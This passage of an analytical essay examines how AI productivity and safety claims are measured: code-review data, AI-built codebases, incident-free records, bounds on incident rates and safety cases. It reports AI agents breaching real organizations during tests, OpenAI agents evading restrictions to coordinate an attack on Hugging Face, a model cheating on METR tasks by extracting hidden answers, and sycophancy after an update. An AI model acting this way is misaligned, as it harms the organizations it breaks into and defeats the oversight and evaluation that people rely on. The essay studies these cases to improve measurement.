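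The researchers then looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Android apps and Chrome extensions also increased, but by less. Yet total use of each month's new apps in their first three months was flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

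Demirer and colleagues' data show that the number of apps grew much faster than their audience. The data are not enough to support their further conclusion that the extra apps did not make consumers better off, even by serving unusual tastes. If the number of new apps doubles while the share reaching ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings still rises by a third. Some of those could be niche programs that suit their few users better than anything before. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit may lie. The researchers say they can't tell whether the new apps are poor or people haven't found them.

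The choice between counting commits and counting releases can change an estimate of AI's monetary value by a factor of more than three. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated that AI had raised American programmers' output by 2.4%, measured in commits, and valued the gain at $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion a year. The calculation treats an extra commit as worth as much as an average one. Among Demirer's autocomplete users, releases rose by a little over a quarter as much as commits. Scaling the estimate by that ratio would give roughly $3 billion to $4 billion. Releases aren't a perfect measure of value either, and the paper argues that its estimate is almost certainly too low, partly because laboratory experiments found larger gains.

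### Who checks the extra work

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, rose by a factor of 2.31.

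AI didn't necessarily cause all of that. Developers started using the tools in different months, so He and colleagues could compare each person's change in output with that of coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed over the same period. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give increases of 14% and 18%, and the 18% is not statistically significant. These methods probably understate an effect that grows with practice, because they attribute the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. It is fairly certain that AI use increased output, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

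He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that people weren't inflating the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the company's public target. Output also rose when each developer started using AI, rather than when the company announced the target. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. The 2.6-fold rise in bug fixes is harder to interpret because the company's data don't show whether the fixes repaired old faults or faults in the new code.

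Human review did not keep pace with the growth in pull requests. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the review figures apply to the same dates, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 100. Automated reviewers covered much of the difference, and the company had begun to let some changes through with no human approval.

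Reverts, in which a team undoes a change it has merged, stayed flat as a share of all pull requests. This is reasonable evidence that quality didn't collapse, since much more broken code would have led to more reverts. It is much weaker evidence that quality held up, because someone has to notice a fault and trace it to a particular change before reverting it, and fewer people were looking. Code that works but is hard to maintain rarely leads to a revert. He and colleagues make the same reservation. They also regard the company as a near-best case because it put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. In its older code, the gain was 12% and not statistically significant.

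Pull requests in public projects can be merged with little review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people had written together with AI received no review or comment from anyone but the submitter. For contributors from outside the project, the share was 87%. Pull requests from AI agents alone got much more scrutiny. Reviewers may be more wary of changes labelled as a machine's work than of those with a person's name on them.

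*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that across 224 organizations with AI projects, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people accounted for it. This is a reason to doubt that people skip review because the code is AI-written.

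Merge speed is also a poor measure of quality. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's. One agent's pull requests merged fastest, and the paper suggests this may be because developers give it simpler jobs. In He's company, AI-written changes spent about 20% longer in review than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

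Automated tests are cheaper than reviewers, but they pass work that reviewers would reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects in which a fix counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged and 296 fixes written by AI. It did not tell them which fixes were AI's.

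The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human fixes, although all of them had been good enough to merge at the time. METR therefore scored the models relative to that 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the bug.

The models had one attempt, whereas human developers normally get comments and try again. METR says that better prompting might solve many of the problems, so the result isn't a limit on what the models could do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The 68% figure also shows that acceptance depends partly on who is reviewing and when, so two companies with the same number of merged changes may have applied very different standards.

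### Anthropic's share of AI-written code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, the company reported in another post that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic also reports finding no sustained doubling of its pace, which is compatible with both figures.

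The 80% is a share of accepted code, so it doesn't measure how much the total has grown. If Anthropic's engineers still write as much code by hand as before, an 80% share means the company now merges five times as much code. If they have handed most of their coding over to Claude, the total may hardly have changed. Research also involves more than writing code. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time on a project, and the rest goes to choosing what to try, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean. If Claude writes 80% of the code instantly, the project takes 76% as long as before, which makes it about 1.3 times as fast.

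Similarly, if Claude leads 26% of the work, and that share is all added to what people got done before, total output is 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times what it was. For output to double, people would also have to get 48% more done in the part they lead. That is possible, since they use Claude there as well, but it doesn't follow from the 26% figure.

The absence of a doubling doesn't prove that Claude contributes little, since a company whose pace had risen by 35%, or even by 90%, could truthfully report that its pace hadn't doubled. The trend also matters, because output would double if Claude came to lead half of the work, people still did as much as before, and the work Claude led was worth as much as theirs.

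Anthropic sells Claude and used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude led. Its finding about pace is more persuasive than the two shares, since a company has little reason to understate how much its product helps. Outside researchers could test the 26% by taking a random sample of tasks and judging for themselves whether Claude led each one.

### Two generated codebases and their tests

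In January 2026, Cursor published an account of hundreds of agents building a web browser from scratch. According to Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files. In May, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the work took 11 days and added more than a million lines. The two projects produced about the same amount of code, but Bun's had a far stronger check.

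| Project | Size | Check reported | State when described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Over 1 million lines in about a week | None beyond a screenshot and the agents' own judgement | Displays pages, with faults |
| Cursor's move to a different interface library | 266,000 lines added and 193,000 removed in over three weeks | Cursor's automated tests | Awaiting careful human review |
| Cursor's faster video renderer | Not given | Cursor merged it | Due in its product soon |
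| Bun in Rust | Over 1 million lines in 11 days | Bun's existing tests, with a million assertions | Running inside Claude Code |

The headline number came from the browser, but the small renderer was further along. Lin argues that new agents could still understand the browser's code and make progress on it. That is a finding about coordinating agents, but it doesn't show how well the browser works.

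The share of public conformance tests that Cursor's browser passed would have been a far better measure of how well it worked than its line count. These tests check whether a browser behaves as it should. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post named after Lin's, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recalled predicting that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. He had expected suites of these tests, which he called the "cheat code", to make the job much easier. Conffab's copy of the post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), includes his description of how Cursor's browser displayed Google's homepage. The page looked mostly right, but the buttons had the wrong style, a huge plus icon floated beside one of them, and the name on the tab was garbled.

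Bun's tests were a strong check because people had written them for the Zig version, before the Rust code existed, so an agent couldn't satisfy them by redefining the task. They were also written in a language other than Zig or Rust, so they applied unchanged to the new version. Sumner also had separate copies of Claude review every change. The reviewers saw only the change, with instructions to assume that it was wrong, and they caught memory errors in code that had compiled successfully. Still, a model reviewing another copy's work may miss the mistakes it tends to make.

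The number of commits is almost meaningless here. Sumner reports 6,502, but *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's log, found that 73% of them came less than 30 seconds after the one before. Compiling the code takes minutes, so the agents were saving code that nobody had yet tried to run. Sumner writes that "absolutely none of it worked yet" when the first full draft was finished.

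The tests had limits too. The old version had passed the same tests but kept crashing and leaking memory, which is why Sumner wanted a new one. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors, but not in code that switches off its safety rules, and the translation still contained some code that did this. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* says the team would gradually reduce the amount of such code.

By July, the Rust version of Bun was in use. Sumner reported that Claude Code had run on it since June 17 and that "barely anyone noticed". Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns both products, so an outside check was useful. Willison inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun that hadn't yet been released publicly, which was consistent with Sumner's claim.

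If users don't notice a translation, that is a good sign that it preserved what the program did. Showing that it also delivered the benefit Sumner wanted would require comparing crashes and leaks before and after. The fourth stage takes longer still. A developer's post, *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026), attacked the merge as "AI slop" and argued that it had lost Bun its users' trust, but conceded that it was probably too early to say whether the decision was technically good. Nobody will know whether people can maintain a million lines of code that none of them wrote until they have to change it.

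### Crystals and proofs

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that an AI system called GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. About 380,000 of them were stable according to its calculations, meaning they shouldn't break down into other compounds. Laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. Those 736 don't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make the rest.

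In a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list of stable structures and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements that make practical use unlikely. They proposed calling the entries compounds rather than materials, because a material must have a function.

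Their criticism is more about the description than the science. A list of plausible compounds can save a chemist months if it includes the one she needs, just as a long list of candidate drugs helps even though nearly all of them fail. But finding out whether a single compound is any good takes days or weeks in a laboratory, and a calculation that takes a computer minutes can't replace that work.

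Mathematics is different because a computer can check proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors. The count therefore includes both theorems that a program has verified and arguments that a mathematician still has to check. The release supplied many of the solutions on Epoch AI's Erdős list as of the end of October.

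Output counts are easiest to defend when the check is easy to run and complete, because the number of artifacts that pass is then close to the number of results achieved. A Lean proof shows that a statement is true, even if nobody trusts the model that wrote it. Bun's tests, by contrast, cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

Lean checks a proof only against the statement it was given, so a person has to confirm that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers don't include negatives. A careless translation can therefore turn a hard problem about differences into an easy one, and Lean will accept the proof. Checking a one-page statement is far less work than checking its proof, but someone has to do it for every theorem counted.

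Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. If a Lean proof is more than a million lines long, as one of OpenAI's was, they are unlikely to learn a method from it that they can use on other problems.

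## Incident-free use and safety activity as evidence of safety

Counts of letters, apps and proofs don't include any harm those outputs caused. If the hospital asks its vendor whether the assistant is safe, the vendor might reply that doctors elsewhere have used it a million times without a known incident. It might instead describe its safety work, such as the hours testers spent red-teaming the assistant (trying to make it misbehave), the accounts the vendor banned and the requests the assistant refused. Or it might report a measured rate of harm, such as 2 dangerous doses in a random sample of 10,000 letters.

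A measured rate is the most direct evidence for a safety claim. Incident-free use can also support a claim about the rate, but only under several assumptions. Safety work may well reduce harm, but total hours, bans or refusals don't measure how much remains.

### What zero incidents show

A string of uses without an incident puts an upper bound on a system's incident rate, by the same rule that bounds its success rate after a string of failed attempts. Suppose each use independently has the same probability p of causing an incident. The chance that n uses all pass without incident is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n.

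A million sessions without an incident rule out, at 95% confidence, any incident rate above 3 in a million. A service that then handles a billion sessions could still cause up to 3,000 incidents. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. A hospital could tolerate 3,000 misspelt names but not 3,000 lethal doses.

The bound also assumes that somebody notices every incident. If people detect only a share d of them, the chance of a clean record becomes (1 − dp)^n and the bound becomes 3/(dn). If they detect a tenth of incidents, a million clean sessions are consistent with a rate of up to 30 incidents per million sessions, or 30,000 in a billion. If nobody can estimate d, the clean record gives no bound. A company can estimate d by planting known incidents in its logs and counting how many its monitors catch, as long as the planted incidents resemble real ones.

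Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show that an absence of reported incidents can be misleading if nobody has looked for them. In these tests, a model looks for information hidden on a simulated network. *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (O'Neill and Ghaffary) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the test environment connected to the internet. The three incidents involved six runs, according to Kumari's *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests*.

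Before the review, Anthropic knew of no such incident, so applying the 3/n rule to those runs would have put the rate below 1 in 47,000. Anthropic then read the records and found a rate of about 1 in 23,500, twice that limit.

The 3/n bound is the most that a clean record can rule out, but a buyer may also want to know how likely further use is to be free of failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated this for an observer with no prior opinion about a program. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). If we count sessions instead of hours, a million clean ones leave an even chance of at least one incident in the next million, and about one chance in a thousand that the next billion will all be clean.

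An observer who already has good reason to think the system safe can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier reason. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants to claim, after a thousand hours of testing, that a system typically runs a million hours between failures. That person essentially has to believe the claim before the test starts.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA, also in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software that must fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

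A chatbot that handles a billion sessions a week gets more exposure in days than an aircraft computer gets in decades. For popular AI products like this, the weaknesses of an incident-free record as evidence of safety are usually that incidents may have gone unnoticed and that future use may differ from past use.

### Assumptions that fail for AI systems

Developers frequently change an AI model, its instructions or the harness around it. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the same problem in ordinary debugging, where a repair can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much worse that fault may be. They conclude that the only way to be confident about a repair seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused.

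Read strictly, this resets the count of incident-free sessions at every update. A company with a million sessions a month and a monthly update could never show from use alone that its incident rate is below 3 in a million, even after ten years without an incident. That is too strict for most updates, which leave most behaviour unchanged. But to carry the count across an update, the company needs a reason to believe that the update did not change the dangerous behaviour. That is hard to know in advance, as OpenAI found when an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter people.

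Companies also point to their record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all n products built with a developer's methods have been safe, an observer who started with no opinion about those methods should put the chance that the next one is safe at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases, that is 11/12, or about 92%. An 8% chance of a dangerous release is far too high for anything critical. They also think the formula's assumptions are probably optimistic, because nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

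New users bring new kinds of input. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. A million error-free discharge letters for adults would be weak evidence that a system could write safe letters for a children's ward, because children's doses depend on body weight.

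Failures of AI systems also tend to come in groups. Suppose the million letters came from 50 hospitals and a fault appears only with one make of patient-record software. Either all of a hospital's letters are then at risk or none are, so the sample for this fault is 50 hospitals, not a million letters. Up to about 6% of hospitals could have the problem.

Four of Anthropic's six runs came from a single exercise, in which the invented target shared its name with a real company, so treating them as six independent failures would overstate how much the review revealed about the underlying rate. OpenAI's agents even communicated with each other during the tests that led to their July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents got round restrictions meant to prevent this. METR's investigation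 found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. A long period without incidents can precede an event like this, because whatever leads one agent to misbehave may reach hundreds of others within hours.

The assumption of a constant failure rate does not hold when a system faces attackers. Ordinary users may enter a wording that defeats a model's safeguards once in a billion prompts. An attacker searches for that wording, uses it every time and can post it online for others. A billion sessions without an incident therefore give no upper bound on how often a determined attacker will succeed. Butler and Finelli note that the analysis is even harder when the failure probability varies over time, because testers must estimate the rate separately for each point in time.

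### How late incidents come to light

Incidents can stay unknown for months even when the developer has a record of them. The table gives the dates for two cases from 2026.

| | Breach | Developer identified it | Developer told those affected | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, earliest case | April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | by August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |

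Anthropic started reading its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to the news agency ANI. It found all three incidents within a day. The earliest had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, apparently because nobody had looked. Two of the three organizations told Anthropic they hadn't detected anything either, and by the end of July the company was still trying to reach the third.

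In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had written up the breach by August 12, after a review covering "billions" of agent runs, and 29 days later it emailed the agency that runs the portal. The agency's staff opened the email the following afternoon.

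The agency's own count of incidents was zero until then, exactly 12 weeks after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticizing OpenAI's delay and promising that investigators would also ask why the government's systems had missed the breach.

OpenAI said that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. This counts for more than a lack of reports to the hospital's complaints line, because OpenAI had a record of what the agent did. If that record is complete, it would include any patient file the agent opened, whereas the complaints line has no record of problems that patients don't report.

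A team can also notice a signal without recognizing it as a warning. Metz and Stone report that a team at OpenAI saw by May 26 that models under test had reached the internet. The attack on Hugging Face came more than a month later. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

The search for earlier incidents continued into the autumn. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reported in late September that OpenAI was still establishing what its agents had done and had just disclosed that they had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reported that OpenAI had notified more than a hundred organizations and that about 50 petabytes of records were under review. *AI agents*, from the Greek business site newmoney, reports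 that OpenAI was going through the records month by month and expected to find more. OpenAI cautioned that a notice didn't necessarily mean an agent had broken into anything.

The rise from one publicly known incident in July to more than a hundred notices in the autumn mostly reflects how much OpenAI had searched, and doesn't show that its agents were getting worse. Delayed detection can also make a system appear to be improving. Suppose a system causes 20 incidents every month, and half of each month's incidents come to light within three months, half of the remainder in the next three, and so on. A chart drawn today would show about 19 incidents for the month a year ago, 10 for the month three months ago and 4 for last month. A manager could easily mistake that decline for the effect of a new safety policy. To avoid this, a company can count incidents by the date they happened, mark recent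 months as incomplete and estimate the missing incidents from past delays.

Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would reward those that don't look for them. In Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests* (2026), Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a group that studies AI hacking, said he suspected that other leading companies had incidents they hadn't detected or disclosed. He offered no proof, but a week before its own disclosure, Anthropic also had incidents it hadn't detected or disclosed. A company that reports no incidents should therefore also report how many runs it searched, and how.

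### Proven in use

Engineers sometimes accept a clean operating history as evidence of safety, under rules that address most of these problems. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, lets a manufacturer treat a component as "proven in use" only if its function is limited and clearly specified. The records must cover that specific configuration, used under the same or sufficiently similar conditions, and must be good enough to show that dangerous faults are unlikely.

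ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, quantifies the idea. For the most demanding safety class, a manufacturer has to show fewer than one observable incident per billion hours, with 70% confidence. That takes about 1.2 billion hours with no incidents. The 1.2 comes from the same formula as the 3 in 3/n, since e^(−1.2) is 0.30. At 95% confidence, the manufacturer would need 3 billion hours.

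According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its top safety level but recognizes that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The hospital's assistant could perhaps meet the conditions. It does one job, the vendor could freeze the version for a year, and pharmacists could check a sample of letters every month. Restarting the record at each update would be inconvenient but manageable. A general chatbot fails the first condition because its function has no specified limits. An agent with internet access also fails the requirement on conditions of use, because the websites it visits keep changing. Its developer could still try to show that one narrow function, such as a filter that blocks payments above a fixed amount, is proven in use.

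### Miles without a death

Self-driving cars raised these questions before chatbots did, and their use is easier to measure because a mile is a standard unit. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

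Crashes that injure people are far more common than fatal ones, so researchers can estimate their rate from fewer miles of driving. In a 2025 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for where in each city the taxis drove. Waymo's taxis had about 85% fewer crashes per mile that seriously injured someone. That estimate is imprecise because there were few such crashes, and the researchers work for Waymo, but others can check the published comparison.

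The same mileage shows much less about deaths. Even if nobody had died in those 56.7 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would have been 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. Fewer serious injuries do make fewer deaths likely, but that inference assumes the two are linked, which the mileage alone can't establish. Waymo's software also changed during those miles, so the rate is an average over several versions.

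Tesla's mileage figures show how comparing unmatched driving can mislead. For years, the company published the number of miles its cars drove per crash while using Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, alongside a much lower figure for all American driving. Critics objected that drivers mostly use Autopilot on motorways, where crashes are rarer, that Teslas are newer than the average car, and that Tesla's count and the national one include different kinds of crash. A supervising driver can also take over to prevent a crash. When the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for road type and drivers' ages, most of Autopilot's advantage disappeared.

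Road type alone can make a driving aid look more than twice as safe as the national average. Suppose, as an invented example, that cars crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere, and that the aid makes no difference. If 90% of the aid's miles are on motorways, compared with 30% of everybody's miles, cars using the aid will crash once every 3.1 million miles and the national figure will be once every 1.3 million.

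An AI vendor makes the same mistake if it compares complaints about its medical chatbot with complaints about doctors. People tend to ask a chatbot about a rash and see a doctor about chest pain, so doctors would receive more complaints even if the chatbot gave worse advice.

### Harms that wide use can rule out

Heavy use without a reported incident is good evidence against frequent, visible harm, even when detection is poor. Suppose a critic claims that the assistant writes a lethal dose in one letter in a thousand. A million letters would then contain about a thousand lethal doses. If people traced only 1% of these back to the assistant, they would find about ten on average, and the chance of finding none would be e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000. If none had been found, the critic would have to lower the estimate or explain why detection was far worse than 1%.

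Wide use also reveals harms too rare for a trial of ordinary size to find. In 1998, American doctors began giving infants RotaShield, a vaccine against a severe diarrhoeal disease. Of the roughly 10,000 infants who received it in trials, five had developed a dangerous form of bowel obstruction, too few to distinguish from chance. Within a year of its release, doctors had reported 15 cases to a national monitoring system. Health officials suspended the vaccine, and its maker withdrew it. Later studies put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 infants. The trials of the two vaccines that replaced it each enrolled more than 60,000 infants, largely to look for this harm.

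Fifteen reports were enough because the illness puts a baby in hospital within days, doctors already had somewhere to report it, and researchers knew roughly how often it occurs without a vaccine. Some harms from AI may be equally visible, but others, such as a patient taking a wrong dose months after discharge or a student learning less, are much harder to trace to the system responsible.

A developer who releases a system widely to learn about rare harms also exposes many people to them. This can be reasonable if the harms are small or reversible and the developer can withdraw the system quickly, but it is a poor choice if the harms are large and irreversible.

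### Counting safety work

Red-team hours measure effort, as token counts do. If testers spend 10,000 hours on a model and find nothing, the model may be very safe or the testers may be bad at finding faults. Testers' findings are more informative than their hours, especially how quickly they keep finding new problems. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a military-style command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Early testing removes the faults that appear most often, and the remaining faults take much longer to find, so doubling red-team hours doesn't necessarily double safety.

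A rise or fall in account bans could be either good or bad news. If a company bans 50,000 accounts for abuse in a quarter, up from 20,000, there may be more abusers, the company may have become better at catching them, or it may be banning more innocent people. Checking a random sample of active accounts by hand for abuse would help separate these explanations.

A high count of refusals is also weak evidence of safety, because a system that refuses everything gets the highest count. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and refuses 10,000. Those refusals might include 900 of the harmful requests or none of them. Evaluators need to measure both the share of harmful requests that the system answers and the share of harmless ones that it refuses.

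Newmoney reports that OpenAI's review of its agents cost more than $500,000 a day, and that one person would need about 66 million years to read the records if they were plain English text. Those figures show that OpenAI was spending heavily on the search, but not what share of incidents it would catch, which depends on how well the AI systems reading the records recognize an incident. Anthropic's review was far smaller, but the company published both the number of runs it searched and the number of incidents it found, so outsiders could calculate a rate.

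Activity counts are still useful when they are at or near zero. A company that has never red-teamed a model has no test results to offer, and if no one there is looking for incidents, it can't cite a lack of reported incidents as evidence of safety.

### Safety cases

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation often combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It has a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

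The hospital might claim that, with this version of the assistant and a pharmacist checking every letter, fewer than 1 letter in 10,000 goes out with a dangerous dose. It would argue that the assistant writes a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 draft in 1,000 and that the pharmacist misses fewer than 1 in 10 of those. Its evidence is a random sample of 3,000 drafts with no dangerous dose and a test in which the pharmacist caught all 30 errors that her colleagues had planted. The 3/n rule gives 1 in 1,000 for the drafts and 1 in 10 for the checks, and multiplying them gives 1 in 10,000.

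Showing the same thing directly would take 30,000 finished letters without a dangerous dose, so multiplying the two rates saves a lot of checking. But the multiplication is valid only if the pharmacist is as good at catching the assistant's real errors as she was at catching the planted ones. If the assistant's errors are mainly on unusual drugs that she doesn't know well either, she will miss far more than a tenth of them.

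Littlewood and Strigini describe this problem in software that runs several separately written versions of a program so that one can correct another. Experiments found that the versions failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because an input that one version gets wrong is likely to be hard for the others. Stating the assumption of independence in a written safety case doesn't remove it, but lets a reviewer challenge it, for example by asking for planted errors involving unusual drugs.

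A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors. Those who prepared it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork and did not look for the fault that caused the fire.

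In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The following month, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. Incident-free use can offer little support for such a case, because a new model has no history before its training starts, and a record from weaker models is evidence about a different system.

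Suppose a developer claims that if an agent in the run reaches a computer outside the test environment, someone will stop it within an hour. The developer could offer evidence from attempts by testers and earlier models to get out, but it would also have to show that its staff would notice and act. It could test this by having a colleague secretly open a forbidden connection at a random time and measuring how long the run continues. Repeating the drill 30 times would estimate the share of escapes that staff detect and the delay before they act. At OpenAI in May, a team noticed that models had reached the internet, so a drill that measured only detection would have counted this as a pass.

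## How evaluators connect logs to outcomes

The people who run a drill know when the escape began, so they can match the system's log against what their staff did next. To find out whether an AI system helped anyone, evaluators also need to match its log against what followed, and to estimate what would have happened without the system.

### From a claim to a result

Suppose the invented hospital wants to test its discharge assistant. It starts with a claim specific enough to be disproved, such as "Over six months, fewer patients will return to an emergency department within 30 days because of a medication error if their doctors have the assistant." A claim like "The assistant improves discharge" is too vague to test, because almost any result could be made to fit it.

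The managers then write down the outcome they will measure and how they will analyze it before they see any results, a practice called pre-registration. If they instead tested 20 unrelated measures that the assistant had not changed, there would be a 64% chance that at least one showed a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level.

Evaluators also need to set the scoring rule in advance. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data.

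Each rule has some merit. For example, a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure could understate the model's ability. But METR calls none of the three figures robust, and a company free to choose the rule after testing could multiply its result by more than 20 without changing the logs.

Next, the hospital gives each draft an identifier that links it to the assistant's version, the doctor, the patient, the signed letter, and any later emergency visit. The hospital should start from its list of all discharged patients rather than the assistant's log, because the log would omit patients whose draft crashed halfway or whose doctor gave up and wrote the letter by hand. The assistant may have served those patients worst.

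The managers also have to count costs, including the time doctors spend correcting drafts, and follow patients long enough for harm to appear. A wrong dose of a blood thinner may cause a bleed within days, while a forgotten blood-pressure tablet may do no visible harm for years. A 30-day study can detect harm from the first error but almost none from the second.

### Four ways to estimate the counterfactual

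Evaluators cannot observe the same patient leaving hospital both with and without the assistant, so they compare groups. The four common designs differ in how they choose the group without the assistant.

| Design | Comparison | Main assumption | How it often breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | A lottery decides who gets the system | People keep to their assignment and stay in the study | Those who dislike their assignment refuse to join, drop out or get the system elsewhere |
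| Hold-out group | After launch, a small random share of users goes without | Other people's use doesn't affect the hold-out group | The group is too small, or its members switch to a rival tool |
| Staggered rollout | Places that have the system, against places still waiting for it | Both would otherwise have followed the same trend | The keenest places go first, or something else changes at the same time |
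| Matched comparison | Users, against similar people who don't use it | The records capture every difference that matters | Users are more motivated, or have easier work |

Assigning people by lottery makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. This holds only for the full groups, so evaluators normally analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the system. If the hospital dropped the doctors who stopped opening the assistant, it would be comparing the remaining doctors, who may be more patient, with everyone in the other group.

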